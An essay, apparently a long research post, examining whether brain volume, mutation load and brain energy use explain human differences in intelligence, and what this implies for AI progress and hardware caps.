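The first line can be checked without a correlation. Nave and colleagues found that an extra 100 cm³ of brain volume went with reasoning scores 0.14 SD higher. Ten percent of a 1,500 cm³ brain is 150 cm³, which corresponds to 0.21 SD, or about 3 IQ points. Correcting for the unreliability of the two-minute test raises this to about 4.

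If the whole association is causal and each further 10% increase in brain size adds the same amount of ability, doubling the size of an average brain would move a person from the middle of the population to about the top 4%. An effect that large is not apparent from the 6% of shared variance.

Both numbers are right, but they measure different things. If two people are 45 IQ points apart, the difference in their brain volumes predicts on average about 6% of that gap, or 3 points, because their brains are likely to be nearly the same size. Pietschnig and colleagues make a similar calculation for a 10-point gap and attribute 0.9 points to size, but the figure should be 0.6, since 0.9 is 6% of 15. With either figure, size explains very little of the gap between the mathematician and her reader. Raising someone's IQ from 100 to 145 through size alone, at 3.75 points for each further 10%, would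 take a brain just over three times as large, which no healthy adult has.

For a question about hardware, the 27 points matter more than the 3. They are also far less secure.

The biggest problem is that a doubled brain would be ten SDs above the average, while about 95% of people have brains within 20% of it. A doubling would add 27 points if each extra 10% of volume added 3.75 points, but 37.5 points if each extra 150 cm³ did. Within 20% of the average, the two formulas differ by little more than a point, so no study of ordinary people could distinguish them. The returns could also fall off sooner than under either formula. In the Biobank data, the link between volume and reasoning looked weaker or even absent among people with the smallest and largest brains, though few people were at those extremes.

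The starting correlation is also uncertain. The 432 estimates in the 2022 meta-analysis range from 0.10 to 0.37, which correspond to gains of 11 and 40 IQ points for a doubling of brain size. If only 57% of the effect is causal, which is one rough reading of the head-circumference study, the estimated gain falls from 27 points to 15.

Because IQ points are ranks, nobody knows whether a person with an IQ of 127 can work out a little or a lot more than a person with an IQ of 100.

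A naturally larger brain grew that way from the start, with connections and blood vessels to match, and probably with a proportionately larger demand for energy. The correlation between brain size and intelligence comes from brains that developed this way, so it gives little idea what would happen if someone could add tissue to a finished brain, or double a brain's size without changing how it grows.

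So the human data are compatible with either a modest or a large gain in ability from a larger brain. They rule out fairly well the inference that if brain size hardly predicts IQ, it hardly matters.

### Men's and women's brains

The most common objection to the quantity view is that men have larger brains than women on average but aren't noticeably more intelligent. The Biobank data make it possible to quantify this objection.

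Nave and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between sex and brain volume. Their sample had nearly equal numbers of men and women, so the average man's brain was larger by about 1.2 SDs, or roughly 180 cm³. If each additional 100 cm³ raised reasoning by 0.14 SD, men should have outscored women by about a quarter of an SD, or nearly 4 IQ points. But Nave and colleagues found only small sex differences on every test.

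The comparison with the study's own prediction is stronger evidence than equal average IQs would be, because the makers of standard IQ tests have long avoided questions that strongly favour one sex. Brain volume and reasoning still correlated at 0.16 among women alone and 0.15 among men alone, with similar slopes. Although larger brains go with higher scores within each sex, the difference in brain size between the sexes seems to bring little or no difference in scores.

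Body size doesn't fit the data well as an explanation, although men are larger all over and some of their extra brain tissue might serve a larger body. Adjusting for height lowered the overall correlation only from 0.21 to 0.19, so most of the link between volume and reasoning is independent of height. Nave and colleagues suggest that other features of women's brains make up for the smaller volume, and mention that women have a thicker cortex.

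A supporter of the quantity view can accept that, because size could still be a real cause if something else compensates. But if ordinary development can compensate by nearly 4 points, then structure can offset a difference of more than 10% in tissue. It may also be that raw volume isn't what matters within each sex either, which would count against the quantity view.

### Enlarged brains and missing tissue

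Some people have abnormally large brains and score low on intelligence tests. Certain mutations in *PTEN*, a gene that normally restrains cell growth, can cause an oversized brain together with autism or intellectual disability. In these cases, the extra tissue results from faulty brain development and brings no visible benefit.

The link between brain size and ability can also disappear in people whose brains are not especially large. In one study of three-year-old boys in the 2022 data, brain volume correlated with test scores at 0.35 in 49 healthy children and at 0.01 in 110 patients. In another study, the correlations were 0.38 in 216 healthy people and 0.05 in 240 patients. These differences are unusually large. Across all the clinical samples, which included people with autism, brain injuries and schizophrenia, Pietschnig and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.21, only slightly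 below the figure for healthy people.

Additional healthy tissue may still help, other things being equal. But that condition matters, because a larger brain is an advantage only if development has organized it properly, and nobody can tell from its volume whether it has.

The opposite objection is based on people who manage with much less brain tissue than usual. *Brain of a white-collar worker* (Feuillet, Dufour and Pelletier, 2007) describes the best-known case, a 44-year-old French man who went to hospital with mild weakness in his left leg. Scans showed that the fluid-filled spaces inside his brain had expanded so much that only a thin layer of tissue remained against the skull. Doctors had treated him for excess fluid on the brain when he was a baby. He was married with two children and worked as a civil servant.

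His IQ was 75, and about 95% of people score higher. He scored 84 on verbal tasks and 70 on non-verbal tasks. Popular accounts often present him as proof that a person needs hardly any brain, and they tend to leave out his IQ.

He still did far better than anyone would have guessed from the scans, and a theory that every part of the brain is indispensable can't explain this. The quantity view roughly fits his case. At 3.75 points for each 10%, it predicts an IQ of 75 for a brain about half the usual size. This match is very weak evidence, because slow pressure can squeeze tissue as well as destroy it, so a scan that shows a thin layer doesn't show how many neurons he had lost. Also, no one knows what he would have scored without the illness.

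## The view that human differences are mostly faults in one shared design

A healthy brain would probably do better than the French civil servant's, but only because it lacks the damage, so nobody would study his scans to learn how to build a better brain. *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015) suggests that many differences between ordinary people may also come from faults. The smartest people may have copies of the shared human design with fewer faults, rather than a better design.

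Grace, who studies how AI might develop, was answering the claim that an AI that reaches the bottom of the human range of intelligence should pass the top almost at once. The reasoning behind the claim is that human brains are all nearly alike, so only a small change separates the slowest person from the cleverest. Max H. starts from the same similarity in arguing for low limits on computing power.

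### The rocket cars

Grace imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look the same. Some reach a few hundred miles per hour and others barely crawl. Their owner is building another car, which is still slower than the slowest in the yard. Because the cars in the yard are so similar, he expects the new car to match the fastest of them soon after it reaches two miles per hour.

He is wrong because a slow rocket car with a broken fuel tank already contains almost all the design work that a fast one needs, while another car that is just as slow may not. Grace puts the work remaining at something like an afternoon of tinkering for the first car and two centuries for the second.

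If the baffled reader's brain is like the mathematician's but with more faults, comparing the two shows how much repairing those faults would achieve, but not how hard it would be to improve a system that has none.

Grace also gives the more extreme example of a dead person's brain, which can closely resemble a living one. AI surpassed the abilities of the dead years ago but did not then quickly match those of the living. One reader objected that a dead brain lacks the electrical activity that matters most. Grace agreed that the two differ in an important way and said her point was that structures that look alike can perform very differently. The example is less useful for comparing brains at equal power, because a dead brain uses no power.

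### Why harmful mutations persist

Grace's other argument is that people would differ in ability no matter how hard it was to improve the brain. This argument depends on how harmful mutations spread and disappear.

Cells occasionally make mistakes when they copy DNA. Each person inherits around 70 new mutations, according to *The evolution of personality disorders*, a review of evolutionary explanations. Most of these mutations either have no noticeable effect or do some harm, and improvements are rare. About half of human genes play a part in the nervous system, so some of the harm affects the brain.

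Natural selection removes harmful variants, but slowly. Someone with a slightly harmful variant has slightly fewer surviving children on average, so the next generation contains slightly fewer copies of it. Meanwhile, new mutations keep occurring.

Suppose each child has, on average, one new variant that slightly impairs the brain, and each such variant reduces a person's number of surviving children by 1%. These numbers are invented. Starting from a population with no harmful variants:

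- after one generation, people carry an average of 1
- in the next generation, selection removes 1% of these and one more arrives, which makes 1.99
- after 100 generations, people carry about 63
- once they carry 100, selection removes one per person in each generation and one arrives, so the average stays at 100

Geneticists call this mutation–selection balance, and a person's mutation load is the harmful variants they carry. If *U* new harmful variants arise per child and each reduces the number of surviving children by a fraction *s*, the average load settles at *U*/*s*.

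Not everyone carries exactly 100, because chance decides which variants a child inherits. If the variants are scattered at random, the SD of the load is the square root of the average, here 10. About two-thirds of people would carry between 90 and 110. If each variant costs *c* IQ points, then

SD of IQ from this cause = *c*√(*U*/*s*)

If each variant lowers IQ by one point, the resulting SD would be 10 points, a large part of the population's 15-point SD.

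The formula includes the mutation rate, the strength of selection and the harm each variant does, but not the difficulty of designing a better brain. The same spread of ability would appear whether a better brain needed one simple change or centuries of engineering, so Grace concludes that we can't infer from the spread which is true. *The range of human intelligence*, a later page from AI Impacts, the research project that published her essay, compares this to breaking a random piece of a machine. Doing so often makes the machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random piece would improve it.

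Grace allows that the spread would be informative if the harm from a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of designing a slightly more intelligent human. Her argument requires only a reasonable chance that mutations cause a lot of the variation, and she doesn't claim to know that they cause most of it.

The balance would also explain why cognitive ability still varies for genetic reasons even though it seems to be under selection, which *Genomic analysis of family data reveals additional genetic effects on intelligence* describes as a paradox. If higher ability helped our ancestors survive and have children, selection should have used up most of that variation long ago, but a steady supply of new faults would replace what selection removed. *The Effect of Paternal Age on Offspring Intelligence and Personality* cites an argument by Penke and colleagues that intelligence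 is especially exposed to harmful mutations because it depends on so many genes.

### How far people fall below the peak

Beren (2022), in *The scale of the brain vs machine learning*, compared the brain with modern AI systems to judge how close AI was to human ability. In a LessWrong discussion of the human range the following year, Beren took a stronger position than Grace's, arguing that most human variation comes from harmful mutations that push people below a peak. On this view, performance is much easier to destroy than to gain, so people are spread over the whole range from zero to the peak, and the average person is well below what a human brain could do. Beren therefore expected improving AI systems to spend a long time within the human range, as did chess programs, which took about forty years to go from mediocre play to world champion.

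Beren found it odd that people don't cluster tightly around the peak. The numerical example suggests that they do cluster, but far below it. With an average of 100 faults per person and a standard deviation of 10, even the luckiest person in a million would carry more than 50. If faults are that numerous, von Neumann's brain also had many of them, though fewer than other people's.

A brain with no faults would be 10 of these SDs above the average. With 10,000 variants instead of 100, the same calculation puts it 100 SDs above. Scott Alexander's 2017 Slate Star Codex essay *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* mentions a calculation by the physicist Stephen Hsu with the same result, that genetic engineering taken to its limit could produce people 100 SDs above average. Alexander admits this sounds absurd. The calculation assumes that effects too small to notice in ordinary people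 would keep adding up in a brain unlike any that has ever existed. An IQ of 1,000 or so also has no meaning on a scale that ranks people.

Alexander also thought that mutation load left too much unexplained. It might account for the gap between an average person and Einstein, but the gap between a mouse and an average person seemed to him far larger. He then combined mutation load with a much higher human peak. On an imaginary scale where a mouse scores 10 and a chimpanzee 20, Einstein might score 200, an average person 100 and a very slow person 50. Faults could then spread people over a huge range without bringing anyone down to a chimpanzee's level. He chose the numbers to show that this is possible and did not base them on measurements.

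### Rare variants

If the fault account is right, the variants that do the most damage should be the rarest, which geneticists can test. In the example, a variant ten times as harmful would settle at an average of 10 copies per person instead of 100.

In an early test in 2014, *The total burden of rare, non-synonymous exome genetic variants is not associated* compared the number of rare variants in the protein-coding genes of 1,596 Scots with their test scores at age 11 and again in their seventies. No link remained after correction for the number of statistical tests. But a simple count gives the same weight to a variant that disables an important gene as to one that hardly alters a protein, and 1,596 people are too few to detect a small effect.

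Larger studies have since found the link. In *The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023) analysed genetic data from 454,787 UK Biobank participants. They focused on truncating variants, which cut a gene's instructions short so that the affected copy usually makes no working protein. People with such variants in any of eight genes had less education, slower reactions or lower reasoning scores.

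One of these genes is *KDM5B*, which helps to control other genes as neurons develop. About 1 in 1,900 participants had a truncated copy. They had spent 1.5 fewer years in education on average, and the 79 who took the reasoning test scored 0.55 SD lower, or about 8 IQ points. Chen and colleagues also found that mice with one disabled copy of the gene did worse on a maze than their normal siblings, and mice with two did worse still. The mouse results make it hard to attribute the human result to schooling or family background alone.

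This is what a single broken part would look like in a brain. Damage to several of the eight genes also causes developmental disorders, so some adults with no such diagnosis probably have lower ability because one gene is damaged.

Most people don't carry damage this serious, however. In *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition*, Fenner, Holmans and colleagues (2026) studied 75,188 people who had no diagnosis of schizophrenia, autism or intellectual disability. They looked at genes in which truncating variants are unusually scarce, which suggests that selection removes them quickly. Each rare truncating variant in these genes was associated with a *g* score 0.071 SD lower, or about 1 IQ point, and 15.8% of the participants had at least one. Variants that leave the protein unchanged had no such association, as we would expect if the damage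 itself matters.

If the variants are scattered at random, these results imply that the average person has about 0.17 of them and that they account for roughly 0.17 × 0.071², or less than 0.1%, of the variance in *g*. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because UK Biobank's volunteers are healthier than the general population and people with damaging variants may be less likely to finish the tests. *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development* (Malawsky, Koko and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of about 1% for rare variants in all protein-coding genes.

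These truncating variants therefore give the fault account little support within the normal range of intelligence, and even less at the top. About 84% of Fenner and colleagues' participants had none, and having none would put a person only about 0.2 IQ points above average. The mathematician probably has none either, but that would explain very little of her ability.

Malawsky and colleagues followed 6,495 British children and weighted each child's damaging variants by how strongly selection acts against damage to the affected gene. At age 4, the association between truncating variants and IQ was 3.9 times as large at the bottom 5% of the IQ range as at the top 5%. By age 16, the association had weakened, and there was no clear difference between the two ends.

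Children may recover from early health problems that these variants cause, or their brains may compensate as they grow. The result at age 4 is also somewhat uncertain, because only about 1,000 children took the test then and the researchers estimated the missing scores from other data. Still, the result fits the idea that serious faults mainly explain low ability, at least in early childhood.

Two other results from this study fit mutation–selection balance well. Damage lowers adults' reasoning scores most in the genes where selection against it is strongest. Rare damaging variants the children inherited explained 3.5 times as much of the variance in IQ as new mutations did, so much of the damage persists from one generation to the next.

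### Common variants

Common variants have much smaller effects. In the largest study of education, which Chen and colleagues use for comparison, a typical common variant was associated with 1.4 more weeks of schooling per copy. The effect of a truncated *KDM5B* is more than 50 times as large. But everyone carries thousands of common variants, and together they explain far more of the differences between people.

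The largest study of common variants and intelligence, *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power* (van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues, October 2026), combined data from 490,700 people. Many UK Biobank participants had never taken the reasoning test, so the team estimated their scores from 82 other variables. These estimates correlated at 0.46 with real scores where the team could compare them. Common variants accounted for 16% of the variance in the combined data and 22% in the measured scores alone.

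Studies of twins and siblings attribute 60 to 80% of the variance in general intelligence to genetic differences, while common variants explained 23% of the variance in reasoning scores from Biobank participants' first visit. Part of this gap comes from the unreliability of the Biobank test. Correcting for a reliability of 0.6 raises the 23% to about 38%. The rest may reflect rare variants that the Biobank estimate doesn't capture, including many outside the protein-coding genes, or twin studies may overestimate the genetic share. If rare harmful variants explain most of the gap, the evidence for the fault account will be much stronger.

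The common variants themselves are probably not faults in Grace's sense. A person's two sets of DNA contain about 6 billion letters, so 70 new mutations means each letter changes about once in 86 million copies. If a change at one letter reduces the number of surviving children by 1%, the balance between mutation and selection keeps it in only about one copy in a million. For the balance to keep a variant at even 1%, the variant would have to reduce the number of surviving children by only about one in a million, and selection that weak has less influence than chance. A variant that a third of people carry must therefore do almost no harm to survival and reproduction, or have some benefit that makes up for the harm.

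Common variants look more like small differences in settings than like broken parts. They also seem to matter more at the top of the range. In Malawsky and colleagues' study, scores based on common variants became more strongly linked to IQ as the children grew up, mostly in the upper half of the range. The researchers warn against comparing these scores too closely with their measure of rare damage, because they built the two differently. But on present evidence, a very able teenager is better described as having many slightly favourable variants than as having escaped serious faults.

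This weakens the rocket-car analogy more than it weakens Grace's conclusion. If two brains differ in thousands of small settings that affect how they grow and learn, it isn't clear whether one is a better copy of the shared design or a better design. But chance would still shuffle these settings in every generation, so people would differ whether or not a better brain was easy to design. An engineer with a complete list of favourable variants would know how to adjust a human embryo's DNA but would not have an algorithm to run on a computer.

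### Possible improvements and easy ones

Even if faults explain most human differences, much of the case for organization still holds. Whatever their faults, the reader's brain and the mathematician's use about the same amount of power. A fault in wiring is a difference in organization, so organization would still explain the gap in intelligence between them. Alexander makes a similar point about size, arguing that most mutations that impair the brain make it less efficient for its mass rather than smaller.

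The best human brains show that 20 W can support at least their level of intelligence. If even they have many faults, the limit at 20 W is higher than any person has reached.

On this view, we lose any reason to think that better algorithms are easy to find. A working rocket car proves that such cars are possible, but a man whose car goes two miles per hour can't learn from it how long his own work will take. Max H.'s claim that small changes to a mind could bring large gains has the same weakness. A small change can separate a good brain from a poor one because complicated systems are easy to damage, but improving the good brain may take much more.

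How long a compute cap would help depends on how easy those algorithms are to find. The spread of human ability is consistent with the cap helping for two years or for fifty.

One reader of Grace's essay suggested that computers might quickly become better copies of their own design. Grace replied that the best current AI is by definition the best that anyone has designed, and that it would be strange if developers had a good design but only broken copies of it. Her answer is reasonable but not conclusive, because developers can run a good design with badly chosen settings and not realize it. A large improvement might then take only an afternoon, the time she allows for fixing a broken rocket car.

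Alexander's version, with its very high human peak, suggests that hardware could matter a great deal. He reasons in the Slate Star Codex essay that if evolution raised humans so far above other animals in so short a time, intelligence must be easy to scale up once a certain level of general ability exists. He compares it to a hydrogen bomb, which is very hard to invent but easy to enlarge by adding more hydrogen. If so, a cap on hardware could prevent the easiest kind of progress. But evolution's speed is equally compatible with a few powerful changes in wiring, which such a cap wouldn't prevent.

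AI Impacts gives two examples of findings that would justify stronger conclusions. If human intelligence were improving rapidly because brains were gaining new architectural features, such features couldn't be very hard to discover. And if people became substantially smarter by spending more energy on thinking, that would suggest scaling up a system greatly improves its performance.

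## Whether brain energy use differs between people and follows ability

If clever people's brains used much more energy than other people's, the first premise of the argument from constant power would be false. The figure of about 20 W is an average, so two healthy adults could differ by several watts.

### How much brain power varies among healthy adults

Madsen, Lindberg and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility of cerebral blood flow, oxygen metabolism, and lactate and N-acetyl-aspartate concentrations*, used MRI to estimate the brain's oxygen use in 26 healthy people aged 18 to 35. They multiplied the blood flow to the brain by the amount of haemoglobin in the blood, which carries the oxygen, and by the drop in the blood's oxygen saturation as it passed through the brain. The average in the larger of their two groups, which had 16 people, was 156 micromoles (3.5 ml) of oxygen per 100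 grams of brain per minute, the same as Sokoloff's textbook value.

The spread around this average was wide. On the first scan the SD was 23% of the mean, or 4.6 W for a brain that averages 20 W. But a single scan mixes lasting differences between people with measurement error and with the state of each brain that day. Repeating the scan helps to separate them:

| Time between scans | Pairs of scans | Shared variance | SD of the change, as % of the mean |
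|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 40 | 89% | 9% |
| 6 hours | 10 | 55% | 16% |
| 1 day | 10 | 43% | 20% |
| 7 days | 10 | 56% | 18% |
| 4 to 7 weeks | 16 | 29% | 20% |

After four to seven weeks, the two scans shared 29% of their variance, which is a correlation of 0.54. Multiplying this by the SDs of the two scans, 36.2 and 24.7 micromoles, estimates the variance that comes from lasting differences:

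- 0.54 × 36.2 × 24.7 ≈ 483
- √483 ≈ 22 micromoles per 100 g per minute
- 22 ÷ 156 ≈ 14% of the mean

On this estimate, the brain's rate of energy use per gram varies among healthy young adults with an SD of about 14%, or 2.8 W for a brain that uses 20 W. The correlation comes from only 16 people, and its uncertainty alone means the SD could be anywhere from about 5% to 17%.

Madsen and colleagues think agreement fell over time because people's brains changed, since the scanner had not. That is probably only part of the explanation. They also mention a study that rescanned people after 3 to 54 days using positron emission tomography (PET), which follows a radioactive tracer through the brain, and found much better agreement. If brains changed as much from week to week as the MRI results suggest, PET should have shown it too.

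Measurements with other methods also show differences between people that are larger than measurement error. *Assessing the repeatability of absolute CMRO2, OEF and haemodynamic measurements* (CMRO2 is the brain's rate of oxygen use) cites variation within the same person of 5.3% in two PET studies and 3.8% for one MRI method, against 12% for its own method. Even with that method, variation between people was generally larger than variation within one person. In *Test-retest analysis of cerebral oxygen extraction estimates in healthy volunteers*, the share of oxygen that the brain takes from the blood varied by 12 to 13% between people, and most of this difference remained at a second visit.

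Glucose measurements give a similar result. In *Fully Integrated PET/MR Imaging*, glucose use varied by 25% between people on the first scan and 15% on the second, and by 14% within the same person. Subtracting the within-person variance leaves lasting differences between people, with an SD of roughly 15%.

A brain's total power also depends on its size. If size has an SD of 10% and is unrelated to the rate per gram, the SD of total power is √(14² + 10²) ≈ 17%, or 3.4 W. About two-thirds of healthy adults would then fall between 17 and 23 W, and two people picked at random would differ by nearly 4 W on average.

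Brain energy use therefore varies too much between individuals to be called "nearly constant". The phrase is still fair when the gap to be explained is severalfold, because only about 1 person in 20 would fall outside the range from 13 to 27 W.

The variation is also useful. Since power varies by a sixth or so, researchers can ask whether people with more of it think better.

### Sex, age and the peak in childhood

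Madsen and colleagues found that women had more blood flow per 100 grams of brain than men, but found no difference in oxygen use. The study included only 13 women and 13 men, so it could easily have missed a 10% difference. If men's and women's brains use about the same energy per gram, men's brains use a little over 2 W more on average because they are about 12% larger. Men and women get similar scores on reasoning tests, so the extra 2 W seems to bring little or no advantage.

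Children's brains are a more extreme case. *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (Kuzawa, Chugani and colleagues, 2014) combined PET scans of glucose uptake in 36 people with brain volumes from 402 people, ranging from newborns to adults, according to the news agency Kazinform. Terra Daily's *A long childhood feeds the hungry human brain* (2014) reports that at age four the brain uses energy at a rate equal to 66% of the whole body's resting rate, and at five it takes up twice as much glucose as an adult's brain. A four-year-old uses roughly 45 W at rest, so 66% would be nearly 30 W.

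Other estimates are lower. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* cites an older figure of 44% for a five-year-old, or about 20 W, which is no more than an adult's brain uses. Oxygen measurements also suggest a smaller peak. According to *Glucose metabolism impairment as a hallmark of progressive myoclonus epilepsies*, a child's brain uses glucose at twice the adult rate per gram from about age three or four until nine, but at age six it uses only 25% more oxygen per gram than an adult's.

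If both measurements are right, the child's brain does not fully oxidize a large part of its glucose, so it releases much less energy than its glucose uptake suggests. *Trajectories of Brain Lactate and Re-visited Oxygen-Glucose Index Calculations* argues against such a large unoxidized share. If that is right, at least one of the measurements is probably wrong. Good data are scarce because PET exposes children to radiation. *Impact of glucose metabolism on the developing brain* notes that most of the scans come from young patients, such as children with epilepsy.

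A five-year-old's brain probably uses between 20 and 30 W. The brain is close to its adult size by about age six, and a child's brain uses at least as much power as an adult's, but a child can solve far fewer problems.

Part of the extra energy a young brain uses probably supports extra connections. The density of synapses, the junctions between neurons, peaks at two or three years of age, and the brain later removes many of them. *Approximate Invariance of Metabolic Energy per Synapse during Development in Mammalian Brains* finds that energy use per synapse stays roughly constant as a brain develops, so a brain with more synapses uses more energy. But the number of synapses doesn't explain all of the extra energy, because in parts of the human cortex, energy use per synapse was two to three times the usual level between the ages of about 3 and 15. Jamadar and colleagues link the young brain's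 high energy use to the remodelling that allows it to grow and learn.

Young children's brains use more energy than adults' brains, yet children are less capable, so higher energy use does not always bring greater ability at the time. Comparing children with adults is a poor test of whether energy use matters in the long run, because a five-year-old has had only five years to learn and may need the extra energy to become a capable adult. It would be more informative to compare children of the same age and test them again as adults.

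Brain metabolism also changes during adulthood. Blazey and colleagues cite evidence that the share of glucose the brain doesn't fully oxidize falls with normal ageing. A scan that tracks only glucose could therefore overstate the drop in an older brain's energy use. The 14% spread comes from people under 36, and it would probably be wider in a sample of all ages.

### An IQ gap in watts

The link between brain volume and IQ gives a rough idea of how much power goes with a difference in ability. Take two people 30 IQ points apart, which is two SDs, and assume that power is proportional to brain volume:

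- at a correlation of 0.25, they differ on average by 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 SD in brain volume
- one SD of volume is about 10%, so that is a difference of 5%
- 5% of 20 W is 1 W

One watt is much less than the 3.4 W by which people differ anyway. If the rate per gram is unrelated to IQ, the brain of the higher scorer of the two would use more power only about 58% of the time. For two people 45 points apart, the average difference is 1.5 W, and the higher scorer's brain would use more power about 62% of the time.

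Differences in the brain's power use could explain large gaps in ability only if ability rose very steeply with power, and no evidence suggests that it does in healthy adults. Suppose one person solves ten times as many hard problems as another and uses 21 W rather than 20 W. For power use alone to explain this, output would have to rise with the 47th power of wattage, because 1.05⁴⁷ is about 10. Doubling a brain's wattage would then multiply its output by more than 100 trillion. Even if the two people used 13 W and 27 W, output would have to rise with roughly the cube of wattage.

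The calculation assumes that power follows volume. It would be wrong if able people's brains also used more or less energy per gram.

### The neural efficiency hypothesis

In 1988, Richard Haier and colleagues reported that people who scored higher on Raven's matrices, a set of abstract pattern puzzles, used less brain energy while solving them. They had volunteers solve the puzzles after receiving a radioactive form of glucose, then used PET to measure how much glucose each part of the brain had taken up. Haier's explanation, the neural efficiency hypothesis, was that intelligent people need less brain activity for the same task.

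Only eight people did the puzzles, and in a sample that small, an observed correlation of −0.7 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to −0.94. In a 1992 follow-up, a very small group practised the computer game Tetris for several weeks. After practice they played much better but their brains used less glucose, and the drop was larger in people with higher intelligence scores.

If the hypothesis were true in general, it would be excellent evidence for the organization view, because the most able people would be performing better while using less energy. Later studies found that it holds only under certain conditions. Aljoscha Neubauer and Andreas Fink reviewed them in 2009 and concluded that able people tend to show less activation on easy and moderately difficult tasks, especially in frontal areas, but often show more on very hard tasks. The pattern also depended on sex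 and the type of task. In one experiment, it appeared mainly in women on verbal problems and in men on problems with figures.

The difficulty of the task may explain much of this. The same puzzle may be easy for a strong reasoner and hard for a weak one, so the scan could just be recording who is struggling. In 2014, Beate Dunst and colleagues tested this with functional MRI (fMRI) in 58 people. The more intelligent group showed less activation when everyone worked on the same problems, but the difference disappeared when each group got problems that were equally hard for its members.

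This suggests that brains look "efficient" mostly when the person finds the task easy. A fit person breathes less heavily than an unfit one on the same staircase, but both can be out of breath at the end of a race. Neural efficiency in this sense is real, and getting the same answer with less activity is an advantage, but it doesn't show that able people's brains use less energy overall.

In *Intelligence and Brain Efficiency* (2017), Marsman, Mandl and colleagues looked for efficiency in the brain's chemistry. They measured glutamate, which excites neurons, and GABA, which inhibits them, in 23 healthy adults. People with a lower ratio of GABA to glutamate in the frontal cortex had better working memory (r = −0.80). But each comparison had usable scans from fewer than 20 people, and none of the chemical measures correlated significantly with total IQ.

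### Relative scans and total power

*Resting State Glucose Utilization and Adult Reading Test Performance* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2020) seems to contradict Haier. The researchers scanned 271 healthy Koreans aged 55 to 87 and estimated their IQs from how well they could read irregular words aloud. After adjustment for age and sex, people with higher estimated IQs used more glucose in parts of the frontal cortex and in an area that processes touch. The correlation was 0.21 for these areas together, and 0.23 among the 235 people without a significant buildup of amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease.

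The two results are compatible, because Haier scanned people while they solved puzzles and the Korean team scanned them at rest. The correlation of 0.21 is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers calculated it from brain areas they had selected for a correlation between glucose use and scores. Selecting areas this way favours those where chance has strengthened the correlation.

A more basic problem is that the Korean scans don't measure total power. The researchers divided each person's glucose signal by the signal in the pons, a part of the brainstem. This makes scans comparable across different tracer doses, but it also removes any difference that affects the whole brain. Suppose one person's frontal cortex uses 45 units of energy and their pons uses 30, while another person's use 36 and 24. Both get a ratio of 1.5, although the first person uses 25% more energy in both places.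 A higher ratio can also mean that the pons is using less energy.

To measure absolute rates, researchers need to know how much tracer reached the brain, which usually means taking blood from an artery during the scan. The 13 men whose data Blazey and colleagues analysed had blood taken this way. Even with these samples, the result for glucose depends on a correction factor, because the brain doesn't handle the tracer exactly as it handles glucose. The need for arterial blood helps explain why studies of absolute rates tend to be small and studies with hundreds of people tend to use ratios.

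Many studies of neural efficiency used fMRI, which measures energy use even less directly because it detects changes in blood oxygen levels, which depend on blood vessels as well as neurons. Stiernman, Grill and colleagues (2023), in *Widespread fMRI BOLD Signal Overactivations during Cognitive Control in Older Adults*, scanned 23 young and 34 older adults with fMRI and PET at the same time. In the easier task, people remembered four letters for a few seconds. In the harder one, they replaced each of two letters with the next letter in the alphabet.

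fMRI and measurements of glucose use generally showed the same areas becoming active. But in some areas the older adults had a stronger fMRI signal than the young adults without a matching increase in glucose use. If the same can happen when researchers compare people of different IQs, a difference in fMRI activation may not mean a difference in energy use.

### The energy cost of mental effort

Jamadar and colleagues estimate that goal-directed thinking raises the brain's total energy use by only about 5%, but the changes within the brain are larger. When a person starts a task, the areas it needs use more energy, and the default mode network, a group of areas that are active when the mind wanders, uses less. Most of the change occurs when a person goes from rest to an easy task, and making the task harder adds little. *On the coupling and decoupling of mind wandering and perception* proposes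 that mental activities compete for a limited energy supply, which would explain why people daydream less during demanding tasks.

*An Integrated Perspective of Effort and Perception of Effort* describes an older dispute over whether mental effort uses extra energy. Some researchers think it uses almost none, because blood sugar stays steady while people work. Others point to animal experiments in which glucose falls in particular brain areas during a task, and to human scans that show local increases in energy use. Both sets of results may be consistent if lower energy use in some areas offsets most of the increases in others.

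Most of the brain's energy goes to activity that continues whatever a person is doing. Jamadar and colleagues describe theoretical work suggesting that this constant activity keeps the brain ready to respond. A much less active brain would use less energy but would be slow to start a task.

Feeling drained or wanting to eat after mental work is a poor guide to how much energy the brain used. *Adipose tissue and sustainable development* describes an experiment in which female students ate 229 kilocalories more after a reading and writing task than after relaxing, although their energy use had hardly changed. If hard thinking raised the brain's power use by 1 W, it would take about 11 days of continuous hard thinking to use an extra 229 kilocalories.

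Doing a task raises a typical brain's energy use by only about 5%. This small increase makes it hard to test AI Impacts' idea that people get smarter by spending more energy on thinking. It also limits what neural efficiency could save, because an able person's brain that needed no extra energy for the task would use only about 5% less than a typical brain.

### Mitochondria and general intelligence

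The psychologist David Geary thinks energy matters more than these figures suggest. He proposes that differences in how efficiently mitochondria work are the most fundamental biological cause of differences in *g*. Mitochondria are small structures inside cells that use oxygen to break down fuel, and they make most of the brain's ATP, the molecule cells use for energy. *Neuroenergetics and "General Intelligence"* (Debatin, 2020) summarizes his theory.

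Differences in how well mitochondria work could explain why *g* exists, because every brain network needs ATP and poorly working mitochondria would affect all of them. The same differences could also explain why intelligence and physical health go together, since the rest of the body depends on mitochondria too, and why both decline with age. Rhesus monkeys with poor working memory had more malformed mitochondria than those with good working memory, and patients with mutations in their mitochondrial DNA did worse on cognitive tests than healthy people.

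This theory could still hold if the brains of people of different ability use energy at similar rates, because watts measure how fast a brain releases energy from its fuel, not how much of that energy ends up in ATP. Two brains could both run on 20 W while one makes more ATP from the same glucose and loses less energy as heat.

But there is a limit to how much more ATP one brain could make from the same glucose than another. Full oxidation of a glucose molecule yields about 30 to 36 molecules of ATP, so unless most people's mitochondria fall far short of this, nobody's can produce several times the usual amount. Having 10% more ATP would be like having 10% more power, and it would explain the gap between the mathematician and her reader only if small differences in energy had very large effects on thought.

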